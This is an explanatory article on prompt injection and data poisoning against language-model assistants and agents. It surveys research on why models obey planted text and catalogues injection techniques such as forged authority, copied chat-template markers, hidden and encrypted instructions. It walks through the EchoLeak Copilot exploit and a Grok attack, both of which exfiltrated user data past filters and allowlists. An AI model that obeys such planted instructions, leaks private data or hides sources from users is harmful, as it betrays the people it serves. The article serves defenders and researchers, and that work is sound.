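# Prompt injection and data poisoning against AI systems that read attacker-controlled inputs

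## How attackers reach what an AI system learns from and reads

Prompt injection and data poisoning attack AI systems through the material those systems take in. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model trains on, or later retrieves or remembers, to change its behaviour in a way the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of its operator's or user's. An attacker can do either without breaking into a computer, by writing something where an AI system will later read it.

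Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, most of it from the public web. Companies then connect them to inboxes, search engines and file stores. Strangers write much of what these models learn from and read. A hypothetical company might give its staff an assistant built on a language model, like those sold by Microsoft and others. The assistant reads and summarises incoming email, looks things up in the company's files and sends replies. Anyone who knows the company's address can email it, which is enough for both prompt injection and data poisoning.

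### Training, and who can write to the training data

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large quantity of text. Nobody labels this text by hand, since the next token in the document is the right answer. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but isn't yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using a smaller amount of more carefully prepared data. They give it sample answers to imitate. Then they ask people to compare its answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use the second model's scores to adjust the first.

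Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data because there is too much of it for people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Developers scrape this data automatically, so anyone who can edit a page that the scraper visits can put words into the training set. Some publishers also distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, without the contents. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and put new content at the old addresses, where the next developer to use the list will download it.

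Outsiders write some of the post-training data too. As Vassilev and colleagues note, developers may collect example instructions and human feedback from large numbers of people, any of whom can be an attacker. A thumbs-up button in a public chatbot is an entry point if the developer trains on the clicks. Many companies instead download a finished model from someone else, and a malicious supplier can build the unwanted behaviour into it beforehand.

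Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that is harder to notice because it appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string, an object or a circumstance. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the classifier learned to link the patch with the false label much as it learned everything else. A backdoor in the company's assistant might make it mark any email containing a certain reference number as urgent and approved, while handling all other mail correctly.

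### What the model reads at work

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but its context window, which is all the text it receives at once, changes from one request to the next. The assistant's context window typically starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company wrote before any user arrived, such as to be polite, never discuss salaries, and use the calendar tool for meetings. An employee's message comes next, perhaps asking for a summary of the night's email. The software then fetches the emails and adds their text. If one of them mentions a contract, the software may also search the company's files and add the closest matches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It also adds the results from any other tools to the context window.

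The company wrote the first of these texts and an employee wrote the second. A stranger may have written all the rest. The model receives them all as one run of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

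*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps state over several turns, carries out plans through sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, software sends the model a context, checks the output for a tool call, runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and repeats the cycle many times. This exposes the model to more outside text because every tool returns some, such as a web page, a file, or even a third-party tool's description of itself. More can also go wrong than with a chatbot that only produces text, since an agent's output may send an email or delete a file.

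If an agent saves notes to memory in one session and reads them in another, an attacker's text in those notes can steer an unrelated task weeks later. Chu points out that nothing has to look wrong when the text is saved or when the agent acts on it.

Logs are probably the least obvious entry point. Some fields in these records of computer activity hold text that a visitor supplied, such as the name someone typed into a login form or the web address a browser requested. When a security team asks a model to summarise the log, the model reads that text too.

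| What the model takes in | Who outside the company can write there | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text and images | Anyone who can edit a scraped page or buy a listed domain | Data poisoning |
| Post-training examples and user feedback | Contributors and users | Data poisoning |
| The user's own message | The user | Direct prompt injection |
| Emails, web pages, shared documents | Any sender, publisher or editor | Indirect prompt injection |
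| Tool results and log fields | Whoever runs the outside service or contacts the logged system | Indirect prompt injection |
| Stored documents and saved notes | Anyone whose text the system keeps | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, or both |

Sources differ on what to call the attack in the last row. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with training and classify a poisoned document store as indirect prompt injection. A wider sense of "poisoning" that includes document stores is more useful, because a planted document keeps working until someone removes it, whether or not it contains an instruction.

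### One mailbox, two attacks

Suppose a crooked contractor is bidding for work at the company and wants the rival bids to disappear.

With prompt injection, the contractor might need only one email. The contractor sends an ordinary cover letter and adds a passage telling the assistant to leave other firms' bids out of its summaries. That passage is the payload, the part of the attack that states what the attacker wants done, and it can be invisible to people. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that instructions hidden from the reader of a web page still took effect on the Bing Chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. When an employee asks for the morning's summary, the software fetches the contractor's email, and the payload enters the context window next to the employee's request. If the model follows the payload, the summary omits the other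 firms' bids, and the employee has no particular reason to look for them.

The contractor could also get there without writing any instruction at all. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a paper from 2008, considered an organisation that trains a spam filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it every week or so. The filter was SpamBayes, a popular program that gives each word *w* a spam score:

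$$P(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the training set's spam that contains the word, and $h$ is the share of its legitimate email that does. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 of each kind, and a rival firm's name occurs in five legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0. The contractor then sends 101 junk emails containing the name, and the company marks them as spam. That makes $s$ 101 out of 5,101, or about 2%, while $h$ stays at 5 out of 5,000, or 0.1%, and the score rises to about 0.95. SpamBayes also smooths these scores and combines many of them to judge a whole email, but mail that mentions the rival now looks more like spam. This happens even though every label is correct, since the contractor's emails really were spam.

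Nelson and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on real email. In the broad version, each attack email contained a whole dictionary of words. About 100 of these in a training set of 10,000 (1%) made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. That percentage somewhat understates the size of the attack, because each attack email is very long. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained six or seven times as many words as the entire original training set. The narrow version used words likely to occur in one particular email, and a well-informed attacker could keep that email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

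The injected email takes effect whenever the assistant reads it, and deleting it ends the attack unless the assistant has saved something to memory. The poisoned filter, however, misjudges later emails that the contractor never touched, and continues to do so until the company retrains it without the attack messages. A language model trained on the company's old mail could be poisoned in the same way, though nobody could follow the arithmetic by hand.

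### Injection and jailbreaking

The contractor's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in content that the model fetches or is given, and the victim is usually the person using the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, describes a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied automatically to any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to recite its own instructions, which were to be positive about remote work. In some cases between the two, the user delivers an attack that someone else wrote. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website adds a hidden instruction to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT.

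Jailbreaking is different from these attacks, though people often use the word for all of them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the target is the model's own rules, such as a trained refusal to help make weapons. Willison (2024) wrote a post distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a page on a personal blog, preserves the core of it. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from elsewhere.

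So an employee who talks the assistant into writing malware is jailbreaking it, while the contractor is injecting. Leaving an item out of a summary is an ordinary request that breaks none of the model's rules, and it is a problem only because of who made it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little by itself against injection. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaks among the techniques of indirect injection, for cases where the payload asks for something the model would normally refuse.

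### Harm, and how researchers count success

Security specialists sort the damage into failures of integrity (wrong decisions), privacy (leaked data) and availability (a system that stops working). The missing bids are an example of a wrong decision. An email that gets the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address causes a leak, and moving data out like this is called exfiltration. An injected instruction can harm availability by setting the model a long, pointless task before it may answer, or by telling it that it isn't allowed to use its search tool, both examples from Vassilev and colleagues. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also harmed availability, since it left users with a filter not worth running. Some attacks can also spread as a computer worm does. Greshake and colleagues describe how an assistant that both reads and sends email could pass a malicious message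 on to other people.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated number of tries and definition of success. Both conditions matter a lot. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

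The definition of a successful attack can also substantially change the reported success rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who could write only the content about their own product, which a customer's personal agent then read. Their main measure counted only the recommendations that the customer went on to approve, which is stricter than counting every recommendation. Compared with neutral product text, text with injected directions raised the approval rate in all 18 combinations of test environment and customer model. The average gain was 77.4 percentage points in the most affected environment and 33.7 in the least affected. The seller knew nothing about the customer, but the injected text told the agent, which had legitimate access to the customer's preferences, to find personal reasons for the purchase. Language models played all the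 customers, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

### Origins

Data poisoning is an older idea than prompt injection. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed how to get spam past filters without altering the filters themselves. The first known poisoning attack came in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the SpamBayes work followed two years later. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to calculate a harmful training example. The attacker starts with a mislabelled example, works out which small change to it would most increase the trained classifier's errors, makes that change and repeats. On handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single image built this way raised the error rate from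 between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%. Prompt injection became possible only with models that take instructions in plain language. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a piece of text, obeyed an instruction inside the text instead. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison's post spread it. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that the attacker would be the one typing. They introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing Chat and other systems. Willison had hoped that model makers would offer separate inputs for instructions and data, which is roughly how databases deal with SQL injection, but by April 2023 he had come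 to think this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models are currently built.

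## Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, so developers mark where each piece came from. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect which text the model obeys only to the extent that it has been trained to follow them.

### From a web page to the next token

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to summarise the crooked contractor's website. The contractor has hidden an instruction on the page, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to email the rival bids to an outside address. The software downloads the page and strips out the formatting, including the white colour, so the instruction looks like any other sentence in the plain text that remains.

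The software then fits this text into a chat template, the model developer's layout for conversations. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) explains that templates use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Separate markers open the system prompt, the employee's request and the tool result that holds the page. A program called a tokeniser turns all of it into a list of numbers, one per token, and the model looks up a vector (itself a list of numbers) for each token. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the company or the contractor wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, found that between 62 and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in ordinary user messages, depending on the tokeniser.

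The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from different positions. At the position where the model is about to produce a token, attention computes roughly this:

$$\tilde{h} = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix fixed in training, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight that position $j$ receives. $T$ is the set of trusted positions and $U$ the set of untrusted ones. Removing the second sum would stop the injection, but the assistant could no longer summarise the page, because nothing on the page could affect its answer.

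After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. One token might begin a summary, and another might begin a call to the email tool. Post-training has made the model likely to follow a request with text that complies, so the contractor's sentence raises the probability of the tool call. The markers around the page lower it if training has taught the model to treat text between them as information only. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

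An injected sentence can influence an agent at several steps, because the page containing it stays in the context window while the agent keeps working. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. In runs of four rounds, an injection succeeded 61% of the time if it arrived in the first round, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. The fourth-round result probably follows from the setup, because the agent has no later step in which to act on an injection that arrives in the last round.

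### What databases have and language models lack

SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, has a reliable fix. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname to search for. An attacker can type punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by a command, which the database then runs. With a parameterised query, the developer instead sends a command with an empty slot for the surname. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, then treats the surname only as a value to look up. No surname can change the command, so the developer doesn't have to detect malicious ones.

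In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no built-in separation between data and instructions. Databases and processors handle the two differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, but a language model only ever predicts the next token. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or highlighting the data, can make injection harder but doesn't enforce a separation. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

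On this view, a better comparison is with a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants developers to limit the damage a confused one can do. Part of the worry comes from the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL databases. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and prompt injection may have no fix.

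The contrast with databases is sound, but it doesn't show how badly models must fail, because a model that ignored every instruction on every web page would also only be predicting the next token. Researchers can measure how well real models keep instructions and data apart.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition. Treat the model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short unrelated request $x$, called the probe. The separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs when the probe sits in the data and when it sits in the instructions:

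$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)\right]$$

$D$ measures how far apart two output distributions are. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero because moving the probe doesn't change the output distribution.

Nobody can calculate this average over all possible texts, so Zverev and colleagues built a test of 9,160 items, each with a probe that should produce a telltale word if the model follows it. In one item, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage also contains a probe, a request for the name of a group of crows. If the answer contains "murder", the model has followed the probe. The practical score uses only the items where the model gives the telltale word when the probe is an instruction. It is the share of these items where the word is absent when the probe is data.

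Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%. Within a family, larger or newer models tended to score lower than weaker ones, perhaps because they could do both tasks at once. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which part was data raised its score to 95%, although it still carried out hundreds of the probes. Fine-tuning seven open models raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to fell from 68% to 50%. The low initial scores are somewhat unfair to the models because the test put the data in the user's message, where developers train models to follow requests.

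In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to see why the markers have so little effect. They made five versions of each web passage, each wrapped in a different kind of marker: system, user, tool output, the assistant's answer or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors which markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical in all five versions, the classifier could learn only what the markers did.

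Researchers put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool-output markers. The wording of the messages outweighed the markers in all four open models tested, with a classifier giving "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool output" at most 20%.

How strongly a command registered as a user's words also predicted whether the model obeyed it. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The success rate ranged from 2% when the command registered least strongly as a user's words to 70% when it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, and a framing that sounds like the user might also work for some other reason. To test the cause more directly, the researchers attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, imitating the style of the target model's own reasoning. Rewriting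 the forgeries to remove that style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

### Principle or training?

Pant and colleagues argue that the flaw is one of principle in any design that processes trusted and untrusted text together. Suppose some part of the model has to judge from a vector whether the text behind it was trusted, and that half the cases are. Even the best possible rule makes errors at the rate

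$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Untrusted text also reaches the computation that chooses actions, as the second sum in the attention formula shows. And developers can train a model on only finitely many examples, while an attacker can reword, translate or encode a request without end. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore guarantees nothing about the next wording.

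The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with it. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the distributions overlap deep inside the network. When they tried five familiar attacks on two small models, both refused every time. Their result also doesn't cover designs that enforce a separation, for example by blocking attention from untrusted text to certain computations or by leaving tool-call decisions to an outside program.

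Changing how a model represents data seems to fix part of the problem. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) had the software label data in a way that no typed text can imitate. The model rotates each data token's vector by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in models that used conventional markers. The average success rate of indirect injection fell from 14.7 to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1% on another.

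Developers could therefore add the label that current designs lack, but a label alone isn't enough. In the rotated version of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly from the first layer on, yet the model still followed 41% of the injections in the second benchmark, against 43% without the rotation. Whether a model acts on the label still depends on what it learned in training. David C therefore seems right to doubt that injection can be ruled out with certainty, at least while one network both reads the page and chooses the action. That doesn't imply any particular failure rate, and better training and design can clearly lower the rate.

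### The families of injection

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ sequences of 50 tokens, but attackers use only a few kinds. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets. They sorted a sample by what the attacker changes, such as the request's apparent source or the reason given for complying, while the underlying request stays the same. Most attacks combine several techniques.

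In a **plain override**, the attacker tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and do something else. This works much less often than it used to. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command to upload secrets in a web page, it worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time.

An attacker can falsely present text as coming from the user, an administrator or the boss. In the experiment with 1,000 attempts, declaring that a command came from the user was the most reliable way to make the model internally represent it as the user's words. Newer models may well have learned to distrust the most common claims, but they can't verify a claim from the text alone.

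An attacker can copy the structural markers of the chat template so that part of a web page appears to be a new message from the user or the system. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compares the attack success rates of this method and plain-text injection on two test suites, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, copied markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, copied markers |
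|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

GPT-oss and GLM-4.5 resisted almost every plain-text attack, but attacks using copied markers still worked. Software can delete exact copies of the markers from incoming text, but Chang and colleagues found that slightly altered markers also worked, as did another model's markers, especially if they resembled the target's own. Attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning without using markers. Adding forged reasoning to the web page in Ye and colleagues' upload test raised the attack's success rate to between 56 and 70%. Imitation has remained much more effective than plain override, though these results come from models released by 2025.

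Attackers use white lettering, page comments and invisible characters to hide instructions from people. Hiding an instruction doesn't make a model more likely to follow it, so this technique has become neither more nor less effective as models have improved. Attackers can combine it with any other type of injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV will be scored by a model and contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

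Attackers can encode a request by writing it in a cipher, in another language or in pieces for the model to reassemble. This can work because filters often check only plain English, while the model can read the encoded request. It is hard to tell whether such attacks are becoming more or less effective, because developers can train models on encoded attacks, but more capable models can also decode more.

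An attacker can automate the search for strings with a program that tries many small changes and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The result is often gibberish. In 2023 researchers found strings of this kind that overcame refusals in several models at once. A developer can train a model to resist a known string, but the attacker can run the search again. Damianakis and Psounis note that newer programs, which learn by trial and error, have defeated defences trained into models.

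### An extra question on the quiz

All of these attacks use instructions unrelated to the user's task, which a well-trained model may notice. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) tested a request that fit the task. Howard prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the text that software extracts from the file also contained a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation, and more suspicious additions, including a request for the solver's identity and one involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

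Both assistants solved the sixth question correctly, and neither visibly complied with the suspicious requests. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the question wasn't on the printed page and that it had included the solution for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, and then gave the solution. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

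The teacher had asked for answers to everything in the quiz, and an extra equation harms nobody, so arguably nothing went wrong there. But a seller or a bidder can exploit the same weakness. In the shopping experiments by Wang and colleagues, the injected text changed no facts about the products and gave the agent no new permissions, and the product it promoted always met the customer's core requirements. Perfectly labeling data as data wouldn't have helped much with the quiz, because the questions on the printed page were data too, and the user had asked the assistants to answer them.

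## How an injected instruction leads to theft or sabotage

The hidden quiz question ended up on an answer sheet, where it did no harm. An agent that follows planted text does damage only if it can also reach something valuable and act on it. The attacker has to arrange all of this from outside the system.

### The stages of an attack

Suppose the crooked contractor now wants copies of the rival bids. The contractor plants an instruction in an email and waits for the company's software to retrieve it. The model then has to follow the instruction, the agent has to find the bids with one of its tools, and the bids have to reach a place where the contractor can read them. Some attacks also leave a payload in the agent's memory or send copies of it to other people's agents.

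| Stage | What the attacker needs | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | A place to write that the agent may read | The company limits whose text reaches the agent |
| Retrieval | A user request that leads the software to the planted text | The search leaves out text from outsiders, or nobody asks a matching question |
| Redirection | Wording that passes the filters and that the model follows | A filter catches the text, or the model ignores it |
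| Tool use | A tool with enough permissions to do the job | The agent lacks the tool, or the user has to approve the action |
| Getting the result out | A route to a place the attacker can read | The software blocks unknown destinations |
| Persisting or spreading (optional) | A store the agent will read again, or a channel to other agents | Outside text can't write to memory, or someone checks outgoing messages |

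Companies often try to stop the attack at the planting stage by limiting an agent to approved websites. This keeps the agent off the attacker's own site, but *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that an approved site may have comment fields, wiki pages and third-party widgets that an attacker can write to. An inbox is even harder to close to attackers because it is meant to accept mail from strangers.

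Another precaution is to have the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside text, so that a payload can't add a step. Attackers can get around this with delayed tool invocation, in which the payload instructs the agent to act in a later turn, once the user meets some condition such as saying thanks. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe a demonstration of this against Google Assistant. Researchers put a payload in the title of a calendar invitation, and a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings was covertly livestreamed over Zoom.

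The chance of a theft is the product of the chances of getting through each stage. Leaving out some of the stages, that is:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{sent} \mid \text{followed})$$

Suppose the software retrieves the contractor's email half the time, the model follows it in 20% of those cases, and the bids always leak when it does. Then one email in ten succeeds. Better training might cut the 20% to 10%, so that one email in twenty succeeds, but the contractor can send more emails. Blocking every route by which the bids could leave would reduce the success rate to zero.

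### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally. Each is fairly harmless alone, but most useful assistants have all three. If an agent never reads untrusted content, an attacker can't instruct it. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing, and if it can't communicate externally, it can't send the attacker what it finds.

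The outward channel is the easiest of these to overlook, because any tool that can open a web page or load an image can send data out, not just an email tool. Whoever runs a web server can log the full address of every request it receives, so an attacker can steal a password by having the AI system add it to an address on the attacker's server and request that address. A link containing the password also works if the user clicks it.

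One tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), read private code, and publish proposed code changes where an outsider could see them. Users can also create the combination by connecting tools from different makers, none of whom controls the whole set. Willison lists 14 affected products from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data got out, which stops the known theft but doesn't stop the model from following the planted text.

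The contractor doesn't need a password for the company's files, because the assistant already has the employee's permissions. When the assistant opens the bids, the file server checks those permissions and releases the files. The assistant is a "confused deputy", using the employee's authority on the contractor's behalf. As Chu notes, the harm in attacks on agents comes from a combination of authorised actions. The misuse is hard to spot from any one step, because an assistant has ordinary reasons to read an email, open a file and load an image.

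Willison's three conditions cover only theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or open someone's internet-connected windows needs an AI system that reads untrusted content and has a suitable tool. The system doesn't need access to private data or a way to send data out. An attacker can also profit from private data without receiving it, as the sellers did in the shopping experiments by Wang and colleagues.

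### EchoLeak

The AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. An entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The most detailed account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of the research group that found the flaw.

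The email first had to be among the texts that Copilot retrieved. Systems like this commonly cut documents into chunks, turn each chunk into a vector, and fetch the chunks whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the question and $c$ is that of the chunk, and the value is 1 when they point the same way. A short malicious email has one vector and is retrieved only for questions close to it. The researchers wanted vectors spread over many topics, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation. They found that random misspellings could lower a text's similarity to the original to 0.7 in one OpenAI embedding model, while a language model should still interpret both versions correctly. But they didn't know which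 embedding model Copilot used, so they took the simpler approach of writing one long email that repeated the instructions under different headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, to make each chunk match different questions.

Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch prompt injections. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions in their email to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. A classifier strict enough to block this email might also have blocked a lot of ordinary office mail, which is full of requests.

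The payload was an instruction to take the most sensitive information in the context window and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The context window could hold the whole chat history and any files and messages Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's high privileges when an ordinary user starts it.

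Getting the data out took several attempts:

1. The researchers had Copilot show the address as a link. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but only in the usual notation of Markdown, the formatting language of its answers. Markdown also allows the address to sit on a separate line, and the filter missed that form. The employee would still have had to click.
2. They had Copilot present the address as an image instead, because browsers load images automatically. This failed because Microsoft had given the browser a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, and the attacker's site wasn't on it.
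3. The list did include Microsoft's own services. A SharePoint address would fetch an outside page on request, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.
4. An address belonging to Microsoft Teams did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the data arrived in the requested address.

The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the employee would have noticed at most a broken image. The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. This is presumably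 why the researchers put so much effort into retrieval.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none either, so as far as anyone knows, EchoLeak was shown to work but never used to steal data.

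It is still strong evidence about layered defences, because Microsoft had a safeguard at nearly every stage and the researchers got past each one. The gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software mistakes that Microsoft could fix in the usual way. Nobody has an equally definite fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another command injection flaw in June 2026, which let outsiders extract information from Copilot. That August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned a further attack in which Copilot revealed a password.

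### Encrypted instructions in Grok

SC Media mainly covered an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa AI developed the attack, and the firm's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes the steps. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains an encrypted block of text, everything needed to derive the key, and a request to decrypt the block. Grok writes and runs a Python program in a sealed-off environment to decrypt the block, then reads the result, which contains the attacker's real instructions.

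A filter that scans the page finds only meaningless characters, because it classifies text without running the code needed to decrypt it. A model can decode simpler ciphers by itself, but the Grok attack used AES-256, a standard modern cipher that no model can undo without running code. The instructions therefore reached Grok as the output of its own program, not as text from a web page.

The decrypted instructions asked Grok to construct another "decryption key", which was really a template for the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and every prompt in the conversation. Grok filled it in, added it to a web address and opened that address, supposedly to fetch more context. The user received no warning or request for approval. Getting the data out was simpler than in EchoLeak because Grok had a browsing tool that would open the attacker's address directly. Delivering the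 instructions was harder because the user had to choose the attacker's page, whereas an email arrives without the user doing anything. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes that an attacker might need to persuade someone to choose the page.

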